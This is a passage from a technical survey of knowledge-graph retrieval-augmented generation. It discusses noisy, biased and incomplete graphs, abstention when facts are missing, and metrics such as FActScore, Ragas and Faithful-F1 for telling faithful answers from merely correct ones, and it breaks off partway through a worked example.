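Extracted graphs also accumulate triples that are off-topic or contradict each other, because a model typically reads each passage without seeing what it extracted from the others. When *MemGraphRAG* (2026) filtered out 40% of low-frequency triples (those of a rare type), accuracy rose from 64.85% to 65.28%. The paper concludes that many extracted triples are irrelevant noise. That seems likely, but the test shows only that its questions didn't need the removed triples. A rare triple can be true, and it may be the only one that answers an unusual question.

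### Can a partly wrong graph still help?

Sui, He and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, found that they can. Their test set, OKGQA, asks for paragraph-length answers to questions such as why Nixon chose to resign in 1974. A language model wrote the questions from templates, and the set grew from 850 questions to 2,050. For each question, the researchers took the part of DBpedia within two hops of the entities mentioned and pruned it from an average of 8,213 triples to 152. A retriever then selected separate triples, paths or a connected subgraph from the pruned graph.

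They scored hallucination in two ways, both of which split an answer into single facts and count the share with outside support. FActScore checks the facts against Wikipedia, while SAFE has a language model run Google searches. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, had these scores:

| What the model received | FActScore | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 55.3% | 82.5% |
| Question and Wikipedia passages | 69.5% | 87.4% |
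| Question and separate triples | 72.5% | 89.2% |
| Question and paths | 75.6% | 90.2% |
| Question and connected subgraph | 75.3% | 90.8% |

The second version of the test, OKGQA-P, damages the graph before retrieval. It makes four kinds of random change, illustrated here with (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, currency, euro):

- **Relation swapping:** two triples exchange relations, giving (Paris, currency, France) and (France, capital of, euro).
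- **Relation replacement:** a triple gets a different relation, as in (Paris, river in, France).
- **Edge rewiring:** a triple gets a different object, as in (Paris, capital of, Belgium).
- **Edge deletion:** a triple disappears.

Sui and colleagues gradually increased the share of altered triples. When a model was given separate triples or paths, its scores fell below those of a model reasoning without a graph once about half the triples were altered. Scores held up better with connected subgraphs. When fewer triples were altered, the graph still reduced hallucination. They add that Wikidata is unlikely to be anywhere near 50% wrong, which is surely right for the graph as a whole.

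This is decent evidence that a graph can be useful without being perfect, but it doesn't show that stored errors are harmless, because the score averages over all the facts in an answer. Suppose a model writes 20 facts, of which 11 are right without the graph and 15 with it. The graph helps overall, but one of the five remaining errors may come from a false triple that replaced a correct answer, leaving a user who wanted that fact worse off.

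The test also doesn't measure faithfulness. A model can score well on a damaged graph by ignoring the false triples and answering from memory, which a faithful system must not do. Many of the random changes make this easy because they are obviously false, such as France being the capital of the euro, whereas Roku's old address looks plausible. Random changes also don't cluster as real errors do.

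FActScore can also miss errors that originate in Wikipedia, because it checks answers against Wikipedia and DBpedia takes its facts from there. If a Wikipedia article has a date wrong, DBpedia may copy it, the model may repeat it, and FActScore will count it as supported. SAFE searches more widely and shows a smaller gain from the graph, though its scores also had less room to improve.

The 50% threshold also depends on the model. Sui and colleagues ran these tests in late 2024 and early 2025. A model that answers more questions correctly without a graph gains less from a clean one, so less damage would probably be enough to cancel the gain.

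### Retrieval from noisy graphs

An error can also misdirect the search. On a multi-hop question, a false triple at the first hop sends the retriever to the wrong entity, and every later triple is then about that entity. Ma and colleagues call this retrieval drift. The later triples may all be true, and the final answer may follow from them.

To see how much the quality of the graph matters, they had five language models extract graphs from the same documents with the same instructions. They then ran several retrieval systems on each graph. These are the F1 scores on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, for an established system called HippoRAG2 and for their own, CS-RAG:

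| Model that extracted the graph | HippoRAG2 | CS-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 22.8 | 66.4 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 46.5 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.6 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.7 | 69.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 66.2 | 70.6 |

HippoRAG2's score nearly triples from the worst graph to the best, while CS-RAG's barely changes. CS-RAG first breaks the question into steps and lists several ways the graph might phrase the relation for each step. It then scores the triples that could complete the step and converts the scores into probabilities *p* that add up to 1. From these it calculates an effective number of candidates:

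*N* = 1 / Σ *p*²

If three candidates have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, *N* is about 1.2, so one of them clearly leads. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, *N* is about 2.9. On HotpotQA, the system continues through the graph when *N* is at most 2. Otherwise it stops following triples for that step and searches the original documents.

This check measures how far one candidate stands out, not whether it is true. If the graph has only one triple for a step, *N* is exactly 1, so the triple passes even if it is false, as the stale Roku triple would.

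CS-RAG's stability comes largely from the documents. With the graph from Qwen-3-1.7B, only 15.6% of the HotpotQA steps passed the check, and the system had to search the text for the rest. Even when a step passes, the answering model receives the passages behind the triples. Ma and colleagues also deliberately damaged a graph, altering each triple with a probability of 10% to 50%. CS-RAG's scores again stayed nearly level while those of the other systems fell, but this test left the documents intact. CS-RAG uses the graph as an index to the text, so its answers can be right where the graph is wrong. A system that has only the triples has no text from which to correct such errors.

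Documents don't help if they contain the error. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini questions along with documents that contained false facts. It answered 96% of the questions correctly with no documents and 71% with the false ones. The researchers then used a model to turn the same documents into a graph for each question. Given the graph and nearly the same instructions, GPT-4o-mini answered 11% correctly. Its accuracy was 0% when they told it to rely only on the supplied information, and 35% when they let it combine the graph with its own knowledge.

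A model that scored 0% may sometimes have declined to answer or reported an error in the documents instead of repeating a false fact. Still, the order of the results is consistent with the idea that an instruction to be faithful removes a safeguard. The drop from 71% to 11% is harder to explain. Perhaps a passage contains details that make a false statement look suspicious, and extraction removes them.

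### Bias in what the graph records

A graph can also mislead even when all its triples are true. An accuracy estimate is based on a sample of the triples in the graph, so it can't reveal a skew in whom or what people chose to record.

Only about a fifth of the biographies in the English Wikipedia are about women. A graph that takes its entries from Wikipedia, as DBpedia does, starts with the same imbalance. Part of the imbalance exists because many professions excluded women for centuries, so we can't tell from the share alone how much editors have added to it. Measuring their effect requires comparing the graph with an independent count.

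Suppose a country has 1,000 prize-winning chemists, half of them women, and the graph includes 60% of the men but only 30% of the women. The numbers are invented. The share of women among the chemists in the graph is then

(0.3 × 500) / (0.3 × 500 + 0.6 × 500) = 150 / 450 = 1/3

Every entry is correct, so judges who checked them would report 100% accuracy. But if a user asks what share of the country's prize-winning chemists are women, a system that counts the entries will wrongly answer "a third". If a user asks for ten examples, a system that chooses at random will name six or seven men on average. Each name is a correct answer, but the list gives the wrong impression of the profession.

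Retrieval can widen the gap between entities with many recorded links and those with few. OKGQA's pruning program scores entities by how well their links connect them to the entity in the question, then drops those that score low. An entity with few recorded links is more likely to be dropped, even if it matters just as much to the question.

Graphs also record some properties far more fully than others. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* checked its facts against Wikidata and confirmed 11 of 12 birth years but none of nine claims about who had influenced whom. The paper attributes this to gaps in Wikidata's coverage of influence. A description of a philosopher drawn from such a graph would give correct dates but might omit the philosopher's ideas.

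The effect is worse if the graph records different properties for different groups. For example, it might list a male government minister's degrees and the offices he has held, but a female minister's husband and children. A faithful model asked to compare the two ministers would describe his career and her family. A reader might conclude that she has less experience, although no triple records this and she may have held more offices than he has.

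The languages of the sources also affect the answers. In a side experiment, Sui and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini subgraphs with material in several languages instead of one. Its FActScore rose from 70.1% to 72.8%, and its SAFE score rose from 88.7% to 90.3%. So the single-language subgraphs had left out facts that improved the answers, though these averages don't show which people or places those facts concerned.

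Finally, some facts are disputed. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found Wikidata questions about Cape Plaka in Crimea and Loaita Cay in the Spratly Islands, both in territory that more than one state claims. Wikidata gave a single answer that a reasonable person could dispute. If editors mostly cite sources from one side, the graph will tend to reflect that side's position. A disputed triple such as (Cape Plaka, country, X) looks the same as an undisputed one such as (Paris, capital of, France), and a model that follows it will state one government's claim as settled fact.

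The experiments on damaged graphs don't test for any of this, because they change triples at random. A test of bias would leave every triple true and vary only which ones the graph includes. Researchers could ask a model the same question twice, first with the full entries for both ministers and then with her offices and his family removed. Any difference between the answers would come from the selection of facts.

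## What happens when the facts needed are missing?

Suppose that Maria has three children, Ana, Ben and Clara, but a knowledge graph lists only Ana and Ben. A user asks how many children Maria has. A system that follows the graph counts two triples and answers "two". As with the count of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes, the answer is false although every triple is true.

The model can't tell from its prompt why Clara is missing. The source graph may lack the triple because nobody recorded her, or it may have the triple and the retriever failed to fetch it. A second search can recover a triple that the retriever missed, but one that nobody stored has to come from another source.

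### Stored but not fetched

Retrieval often misses the facts needed. *KG-Guard* (2026) proposes a way to detect hallucinated answers, and in its tests the retrieved subgraph contained a correct answer for fewer than two-thirds of the questions. Larger subgraphs would contain the answer more often, but also more irrelevant triples.

El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, sorted their system's errors by whether the correct answer had reached the model. They first used the full graph, which contains the facts needed for every question. On CWQ the system answered 35.6% of questions wrongly, and in 86.1% of those cases no retrieved path contained the correct answer. The system therefore failed to retrieve the answer for about 31% of all questions. For about another 5%, the model received the correct answer but didn't choose it. On WebQSP these shares were about 14% and 3%. The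 model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, also helped to steer the search, so a newer model would probably retrieve more of the answers.

In a graph extracted from text, a fact can also be stored under a name the search never reaches. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026) describes a graph with separate entries for "butterfly", "butterflies" and "adult butterflies". If no arrow connects them, a search that starts at one entry can't find the facts attached to the others. The paper's system adds temporary links between similar entries during the search, and a language model discards those that look unhelpful.

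### Does absence mean "no"?

Suppose the graph lists only Ana and Ben as Maria's children. On the closed-world reading, anything absent from the graph is false, so Clara, who isn't listed, is not Maria's child, and Maria has exactly two children. On the open-world reading, anything absent is unknown, so a strictly faithful system should answer "at least two", provided that Ana and Ben are different people. A database that runs a counting query returns 2 without indicating that it counted only stored facts.

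The closed-world reading is reasonable for some data. If an airline's own schedule lists no flight to Lima on Tuesday, there is no such flight. For Wikidata, it is reasonable only when the requested list is complete, such as the list of the European Union's member states.

*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) proves that, if the graph may be incomplete, no hard rule based only on the observed triples can reject every false unsupported claim and keep every true one. Suppose Clara is Maria's daughter in one possible world and a neighbor's daughter in another, and the graph is the same in both. The rule must then treat the claim "Clara is Maria's daughter" the same way in both worlds, so it either accepts a falsehood in the second or rejects a truth in the first.

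The paper also describes a softer approach, which makes unsupported claims less likely without ruling them out. The standard formula for this multiplies the model's probability P(*y*) for an answer *y* by a penalty, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P′(*y*) ∝ P(*y*) × e^(−*λc*(*y*))

Here *c*(*y*) is zero if the graph supports the answer and larger if it doesn't, and *λ* sets how strict the system is. Suppose a model has to name one of Maria's children and gives "Clara" a probability of 0.8 and "Ana" 0.2. Let *c* be 1 for Clara and 0 for Ana. With *λ* = 2, the probability of "Clara" falls to 0.35, and with *λ* = 5 it falls to 0.03. As *λ* grows without limit, the probability approaches zero, which is the probability that the mask in Graph-constrained Reasoning gives to a path outside the graph. The right strictness depends on how complete the graph is, which the triples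 don't show.

### Recognizing that the facts are insufficient

On the open-world reading, a system has to detect when its triples don't settle the question, and then abstain. *Twin Worlds* (2026) notes that even large models often fail to do this, and that developers mainly train them to score well on benchmarks rather than to recognize their limits.

Pham and colleagues designed GRACE partly to measure this. They took questions from LC-QuAD 2.0, a set whose questions come with queries for Wikidata, and ran the queries to find each answer and its support path. They then extracted the triples around the path and made four altered versions of each graph. Of 6,046 candidate questions, 4,028 passed their checks, which gives 20,140 pairs of a question and a graph. For the currency question, the five states look like this:

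| State | Change to the graph | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | Euro |
| Cut | A triple of the support path is gone | Insufficient information |
| Distractors | Extra entities of the same type as the answer, such as the French franc as a former currency | Euro |
| Hubs | Extra entities with many connections, such as Europe | Euro |
| Swapped | The French franc replaces the euro | French franc |

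The four answer options are the real answer, the swapped-in answer, "Insufficient information to answer" and one other wrong answer. This makes abstaining easier than in ordinary use, where nobody lists it as an option.

Pham and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, the whole subgraph. It chose correctly for 62.76% of the intact graphs and 55.41% of the cut ones. It therefore failed to abstain on almost 45% of the graphs that no longer supported an answer.

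They then trained a small network to score each triple's relevance to the question, and added the scores to the prompt as notes without changing the triples. This guidance helped in every state where the graph still supported an answer, most of all on swapped graphs, where accuracy rose by 7.55 points. But on cut graphs accuracy fell to 47.39%, probably because the leftover triples are still relevant. If (France, currency, euro) is gone, (Paris, capital of, France) still relates to the question, and drawing attention to it encourages the model to answer.

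A set of triples can therefore be relevant without being sufficient. To check for sufficiency, the network also gives the whole subgraph *S* a support score *c*(*q*, *S*) between 0 and 1 for the question *q*. If the score is below a threshold *τ*, the system abstains, and otherwise the language model answers. Pham and colleagues trained the network on pairs of an intact graph *C* and a cut graph *B* for the same question. One of the quantities it had to minimize was

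log(1 + e^(*m* − *γ*(*C*) + *γ*(*B*)))

where *γ* is the support score before conversion to the 0-to-1 scale and *m* is a required margin. The expression is close to zero only if the intact graph scores well above the cut one. In validation, the network ranked the intact graph higher every time. But a working system sees just one graph and can't compare it with an intact twin, so the researchers had to choose a single threshold for all questions. They set it with 300 questions kept apart from the test. These are the percentages of correct choices:

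| What the model received | Intact | Cut | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole subgraph | 62.76 | 55.41 | 62.14 |
| Subgraph and relevance guidance | 69.02 | 47.39 | 66.63 |
| The same, with the sufficiency check | 69.02 | 67.85 | 60.10 |

The full system scored 62.78% averaged over all five states, compared with 57.17% for the plain subgraph. When distractors were present, however, the check sometimes stopped the model from answering even though the support path was complete, and accuracy fell below that of the plain subgraph.

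Compared with guidance alone, the check raised accuracy by 20.5 points on cut graphs and lowered it by 6.5 points on graphs with distractors. With only these two kinds of graph, the check would raise overall accuracy if more than about a quarter were cut. But a needless abstention and a false answer lower accuracy equally. For a question about drug doses, a false answer is much worse, so the check would be worth having even if cut graphs were rarer.

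The test also has a flaw. About 99% of the cut graphs, when written out as text, contained an entity named "Unknown", and the network may have learned to detect this word. It can't have relied on the word alone, since it would then have caught nearly all the cut graphs. But real graphs rarely have such a clear sign of missing facts, so the check may do worse on them.

Another system in the comparison, which retrieves connected subgraphs, scored 69.86% on cut graphs but only 31.33% on intact ones. Caution alone is easy to achieve, because a system that always abstained would get every cut graph right, though it would get every intact graph wrong.

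Some developers try to save effort by deciding from the question alone whether to consult the graph. This can't reveal a missing fact, because the question is the same whether or not the graph contains the fact. It can also keep the model from receiving a fact that contradicts its memory. One such filter in GRACE sent only 32% of questions to the graph, and it scored 9.66 points lower on swapped graphs than a system that always consulted the graph.

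When a system abstains, it can tell the user what is missing. The system in *PassiveQA* (2026) distinguishes between topics that are absent from its store of facts and topics that are present but lack the required information. Someone who asks about Maria's children would benefit from knowing whether the graph has no entry for her or has an entry that lists no children.

### Which missing facts matter most

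Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, compared four ways of removing triples. They used 1,050 questions from KGQAGen-10k, a recent benchmark that supplies a small graph of evidence for each question. From each graph they removed up to 30% of the triples, always leaving at least one:

- **Random:** any triples.
- **Question side:** triples that touch the entity in the question but not the answer.
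- **Relation:** triples grouped by relation, starting with the most common one.
- **Answer side:** triples that touch the answer or are one hop from it, nearest first.

They tested 13 systems in four families. Some were networks trained specifically to find answers in graphs. Others prompted a language model with an organized version of the graph, or let it explore the graph step by step as an agent. The simplest just put the triples in the prompt of an ordinary language model. Here are each family's average F1 with the complete graph and the change after each kind of removal, in points:

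| Family | Complete graph | Random | Question side | Relation | Answer side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained graph networks | 68.2 | −3.1 | +11.7 | +1.7 | −12.1 |
| Graph prompting | 48.3 | −8.9 | −1.4 | −8.2 | −12.3 |
| Agents | 80.4 | −8.6 | −3.0 | −6.9 | −14.3 |
| Triples in the prompt | 85.2 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −5.2 | −16.9 |

Removing triples near the answer hurt every system the most, with losses from 10.3 to 21.3 points. It also did the most damage when Wang and colleagues tested two of the ordinary language models with 10% or 50% of the triples removed. The four ordinary models lost an average of 14.4 points on questions with one answer and 30.2 on questions with several. They also lost much more on small graphs (26.7) than on large ones (7.4), probably because a small graph has fewer other routes to the answer.

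Removing triples on the question side had more surprising results. One trained network improved by 24.1 points, and the scores of most systems built on language models hardly fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that the removed triples had been distracting. But such a triple can also be the first hop of a support path. If (Paris, capital of, France) is removed and (France, currency, euro) remains, a model can still answer "euro" because it learned in training that Paris is the capital of France. The score stays high although the remaining triples no longer support the answer.

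MissDiag is a problematic test of faithfulness because it compares every answer with the original answer key, even after the removed triples have made the question unanswerable from the graph. A system that correctly abstains loses as many points as one that makes something up, and a system that answers correctly from memory looks robust. The ordinary language models may have lost so many points partly because they relied on the triples they received. Wang and colleagues did not run the systems without a graph, so the results don't show how much each system relied on the triples and how much on memory.

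### Do systems find another route?

A missing triple does less harm if the remaining ones lead to the same answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, tested whether systems use such alternatives. They ran Reasoning on Graphs, Think-on-Graph and G-Retriever, which selects a compact connected subgraph and gives it to the model as a learned numerical summary. In one test they deleted up to 20% of all triples at random. In another they chose one shortest path between the question's entity and the answer, and deleted one triple from it. The figures are the average percentage of correct answers that each system found on WebQSP:

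| System | Full graph | 20% deleted | One path broken | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | 76.8 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 50.5 |
| Think-on-Graph | 44.2 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 34.6 |
| G-Retriever | 53.4 | 50.9 | 49.4 | 29.7 |

An incomplete graph was better than none, but deleting one well-placed triple harmed every system more than randomly deleting a fifth of the graph. Breaking one path removed 43% of the benefit that Reasoning on Graphs gained from the graph, compared with 62% for Think-on-Graph and only 17% for G-Retriever.

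Zhou and colleagues conclude that these systems often depend on particular paths and neglect others. In one example, the question was which country Justin Bieber was born in. After they deleted (Justin Bieber, nationality, Canada), the graph still recorded that Bieber was born in London and that this London is in Canada. All three systems failed. Reasoning on Graphs answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario", so both had the right region but stopped before reaching the country. The neglected path was better evidence than the deleted triple, since people can hold the nationality of a country they weren't born in.

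Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of the deleted facts may have been impossible to infer from the rest of the graph. In those cases, a wrong answer doesn't show that the system overlooked a path, because there was none.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues addressed this in a later benchmark, BRINK, described in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (2026). They used a program to find rules in a graph, such as "if *X* has parent *Y* and *Y* has child *Z*, then *Z* is a sibling of *X*", and deleted only facts that such a rule could restore from the remaining triples. By default, they also replaced entity names with numbers so that models couldn't recognize them. Restoring the names improved scores substantially, which suggests that much of the systems' success comes from memory.

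El Khatib and Difallah report BRINK's results for questions about Wikidata with names included. For three systems with no special training on such questions, F1 roughly halved when the direct facts were missing. StructGPT, for example, fell from 0.81 to 0.40. The two best trained systems fell less, from 0.78 and 0.79 to 0.62 and 0.68.

But BRINK's rules give likely conclusions, not certain ones. The confidence of a rule is the share of cases matching its conditions in which the graph also contains its conclusion:

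confidence = (cases where conditions and conclusion are both in the graph) / (cases where the conditions are in the graph)

The researchers kept rules with a confidence as low as 0.3. Some low values may reflect conclusions missing from the graph, but others must reflect weak rules. One question asks for the currency of *Annie Hall*'s estimated budget. The remaining path goes from the film to the United States, then to New York, and then to the currency used to measure New York's economic output. This makes US dollars a good guess, but an American film can have a budget in another currency. A strictly faithful system would therefore abstain, and BRINK would mark it wrong.

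Older benchmarks give even less reason to abstain. WebQSP and CWQ exclude every question that the graph couldn't answer, according to Zhou and colleagues. A system that never abstains therefore loses nothing on the full graph.

### Filling the gap from memory

Other developers let the language model supply the missing fact. The best-known example is by Xu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Generate-on-Graph*. They ask for the time zone of Apple's headquarters, in a graph that places the headquarters in Cupertino but doesn't record Cupertino's time zone. The system alternates between three kinds of step:

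1. **Think.** The model breaks the question into parts and decides what it needs next.
2. **Search.** A program lists the relations of an entity, the model picks the useful ones, and the program fetches the triples.
3. **Generate.** If the search hasn't found a direct answer, the model writes new triples itself.

In the example, the search finds that Cupertino is in California and borders Palo Alto. The system gives these triples to the model as hints, and the model writes (Cupertino, time zone, Pacific Standard Time). The model repeats this step several times to reduce errors, then judges which of its own triples are most likely to be right. The system adds those to the evidence, and the model answers.

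Xu and colleagues deleted the triples on each question's support path with a fixed probability, along with every other relation between the same two entities. With GPT-4 as the model, the system answered 75.2% of CWQ questions correctly on the full graph, 60.4% at a deletion probability of 40%, and 55.6% with no graph. A very incomplete graph can be worse than none. With the older GPT-3.5 and a deletion probability of 80%, the system scored 34.4%, compared with 38.8% with no graph.

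Generating triples also helped less than the name Generate-on-Graph suggests. In a comparison with another model on the cut CWQ graphs, the system scored 50.6% with the generating step and 48.6% without it, so most of its success came from the search. *MissDiag* ran Generate-on-Graph on a small model, where it lost 19.8 points when answer-side triples were missing, while two other agents on the same model lost less than 12. A small model stores fewer facts that could fill the gaps.

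The generated triple makes the answer harder to assess. "Pacific Standard Time" follows from the triples in the prompt, so someone who checks only those will call it faithful. But the retrieved subgraph doesn't contain the time zone, so the answer is unfaithful by the definition used here, even though it is true. Having the model check its own triple offers little protection, because a model that generates a false triple may well fail to catch the error. Xu and colleagues accept that some hallucination is unavoidable at this step.

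El Khatib and Difallah try to avoid relying on the model's memory by predicting missing triples from patterns in the graph. Their system represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers, trained so that stored triples score high. To fill a gap, it scores the entities that could complete the triple and lets the language model choose among the highest-scoring ones. With 40% of the crucial triples missing, the system using Claude Opus 4.8 answered 68.8% of CWQ questions correctly, compared with 62.8% for the model without a graph.

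With GPT-5.5 the difference was much smaller, 75.9% against 74.0%. El Khatib and Difallah argue that memory can't explain their results, because the model scores lower without the graph. The lower score shows only that the graph adds something. GPT-5.5 could already answer most of these questions, and it may have used what it remembered to choose among the candidates. A predicted triple is also still a guess, whether it comes from the graph's patterns or from the model.

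In *Plan Then Retrieve* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model searches the web when the graph returns nothing. On the cut CWQ graphs, the system answered 67.2% of questions correctly with web search and 62.6% without it. Users can check a web page, but the system still answers from memory if it reaches its step limit. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) examines how often text can confirm a filled-in fact.

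A system could mark each triple in its answer as stored, predicted, generated or found on the web. The user would then see that the location of Apple's headquarters came from the graph and Cupertino's time zone from the model's memory.

Labels wouldn't help with Maria's children, because these systems mainly fill gaps when a search returns nothing or the model rates the results as inadequate. A search for Maria's children returns Ana and Ben, which looks complete, so nothing obvious would prompt the system to look for Clara.

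## How can a test tell a faithful answer from a correct one?

Most benchmarks for these systems compare the answer with an answer key, so a correct answer gets the same score whether the model read it in the retrieved subgraph or remembered it. Researchers have therefore proposed measures based on the cited triples, the separate claims in an answer, or the steps that produced it. These measures often disagree, and most use a single run of the model, which isn't enough to detect whether the model relied on the subgraph.

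### Comparing the answer with a key

Hits@1 and F1 both measure accuracy. In *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Hits@1 is the share of questions for which at least one of the system's answers is in the key. F1 also counts missing and surplus answers. If precision *P* is the share of the system's answers that are in the key, and recall *R* is the share of the key that the system found, then

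F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the answer key lists Maria's children as Ana, Ben and Clara, and a system names only Ana and Ben. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8, but its Hits@1 is still 1.

Some researchers calculate F1 from matching words instead of whole answers. "French franc" then scores 0.5 against the reference answer "Swiss franc", even though it is wrong.

Neither score depends on where the answer came from. GPT-4.1-mini had an F1 of 47.7 out of 100 on WebQSP without a graph. Nasir and colleagues cite a study in which removing graph retrieval did not reduce the overlap with the reference answers, even though the answers no longer had traceable evidence. A faithful system can also score zero if its graph is out of date or if it correctly declines to answer.

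### Checking the cited triples

Canedo has the model list the triples it used and calculates what he calls evidence faithfulness:

evidence faithfulness = cited triples that are in the subgraph / all cited triples

This catches invented triples, and a program can do the checking if it recognizes the model's notation. When Canedo wrote the triples in Cypher, a language for graph databases, the score was at first 0.686. The models had cited triples by Cypher variable names, but his program searched for ordinary names. Correcting this mismatch raised the score to 0.839.

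A bigger problem is that a cited triple can be real but irrelevant. A model that answers "French franc" and cites (France, part of, Europe) gets full marks. The measure also doesn't account for evidence that the model left out, such as the volume figures in Nasir and colleagues' financial findings.

Even a citation of the complete support path doesn't show that the model used it. As Wallat and colleagues point out, a model that read a document and a model that remembered the answer and then looked for a document to match it can produce the same text. Any measure calculated from the question, the documents and that text must give both models the same score. Telling them apart requires changing the documents and running the model again.

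Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to improve its citations either. Khan and Bhuyan repeated their planted-words test on three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. On Natural Questions, the planted words moved the citation for 12.8% to 14.7% of claims, compared with 14.0% for the model all three were trained from. The study would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points. But Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages, so the results don't cover searches the agents run themselves.

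### Checking claim by claim

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed a measure that has since become widely used. A language model splits the answer into short statements, then decides for each one whether the retrieved text supports it. If *S* is the set of statements and *V* the set of supported ones, the score is

*F* = |*V*| / |*S*|

For example, a model might answer "the euro, which France adopted in 1999" from a subgraph that gives France's currency but no date. The subgraph supports one of the two statements, so *F* is 0.5. A comparison with the key "euro" might miss the extra claim about 1999.

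The score depends on how the model splits the answer into claims. If the answer also mentions that Paris is the capital of France and that France is part of Europe, both supported by the subgraph, *F* rises to 0.75 even though the unsupported claim is still there. An answer from memory also gets a full score if the subgraph happens to support it.

The same ratio works for graphs if the judging model receives triples instead of passages. *HyCE-RAG* (2026) uses the ratio to evaluate a system that retrieves from a hypergraph, in which one link can join more than two entities.

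Dong, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Graph Based RAG System Evaluation Framework*, tried to replace the judgment of support with a search. A language model turns both the answer and the retrieved text into triples. A program then links entities with similar names across the two graphs, and looks for a short route from each entity in the answer to any entity in the retrieved text:

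score = answer entities with a short enough route / all answer entities

Each step along a triple adds 0.1 to the total, and crossing between the two graphs adds 1 minus the similarity of the names. The limit is 0.5.

This method can fail badly. Suppose the retrieved text contains (France, currency, euro) and the answer claims (Denmark, currency, euro). The euro matches itself with no penalty. From Denmark, the program takes two steps to the euro, for a penalty of 0.2, and then crosses to the retrieved text. Both entities count as matched, so the claim scores 1 even though the retrieved text doesn't support it.

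Dong and colleagues report that this score correlated only weakly with the Ragas faithfulness score, though it agreed better with their two human annotators. They suggest comparing whole triples in future work, which would fix the Denmark example.

### Scoring the route to the answer

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations* instead records how the system produced each answer. If *w* is the weight of an answer, the Knowledge-Grounded Rate (KGR) is the average weight over *N* questions:

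KGR = (1/*N*) Σ *wᵢ*

The weights are the 1, 0.5 and 0 of the paper's grounding scale, for answers from executed steps, from partial results that the model completed, and from memory alone. Faithful-F1 combines this with accuracy:

Faithful-F1 = KGR × F1

Here are the results with GPT-4.1-mini, all out of 100. Plan-on-Graph is an exploring system that can correct its own plan:

| System | WebQSP: F1 | KGR | Faithful-F1 | CWQ: F1 | KGR | Faithful-F1 |
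|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 78.0 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

KGR shows a large difference that F1 does not. On CWQ, Think-on-Graph was 9 points more accurate than the model alone, but its KGR was 30.3, so at most 30.3% of its answers came entirely from the graph.

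KGR suits systems that execute queries, where a log records which program produced the answer. It works less well when a model reads a complete support path and writes the answer itself, because the log doesn't record whether the model used the path. A query that doesn't match the question's meaning also gets a weight of 1 if it runs.

Another weakness of Faithful-F1 is that it multiplies two averages. A system that answers one question correctly from memory and another wrongly from an executed query has a KGR and an F1 of 0.5, so its Faithful-F1 is 0.25, although neither answer was both correct and grounded. A second system that answers one question correctly from an executed query and the other wrongly from memory also scores 0.25. Multiplying weight and F1 for each question before averaging would give the first system 0 and the second 0.5.

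### Changing the graph

Removing or altering triples tests reliance directly. *XGRAG* (2026) removes one part *p* of the subgraph at a time and has the model answer again. The importance of *p* is the distance in meaning between the original answer *a*₀ and the new answer *aₚ*:

importance(*p*) = distance(*a*₀, *aₚ*)

*KGRAG-Ex* (2025) compared the effects of removing single entities, single relations and short paths on 128 medical exam questions. Removing paths changed the answer most often for 57 questions, removing entities for 41, and removing relations for 30. This is to be expected, because removing a path deletes more information.

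If the answer stays the same after a fact is removed from the graph, it may have come from the model's memory, but it may also have come from another path in the graph. When Zhou and colleagues deleted Justin Bieber's nationality, the graph still linked him to Canada through his birthplace.

An alteration, like Pham and colleagues' swap of the euro for the French franc, is easier to interpret because a faithful model should give a particular new answer. But Wallat and colleagues note that a model might rely on memory only because the evidence changed. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the original triple, though it does show that the model would not have followed that correction to the graph, which is usually what a user wants to know.

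The test also needs a control, since answers can change for other reasons. Khan and Bhuyan ran their test with and without the planted words, and subtracted:

effect = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | nothing planted)

In one version, Khan and Bhuyan chose passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence and planted words in them. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, but that rate overstates misplaced citation because the model had cited all of them before the planting. Wallat and colleagues had reported 55% for a similar test without this control. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the effect was 11% to 20%.

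For a graph, the natural control is to alter an irrelevant triple and see how often the answer changes anyway.

### Four answers, five rankings

The measures can rank the same answers in completely different orders. Suppose a user asks which currency is used by the country whose capital is Zagreb. The subgraph contains (Zagreb, capital of, Croatia) and the outdated triple (Croatia, currency, kuna), and the answer key has "euro". Four imaginary systems respond:

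- **A** runs a query on the graph, answers "kuna" and cites both triples.
- **B** finds Croatia in the graph, adds "euro" from memory and cites the first triple.
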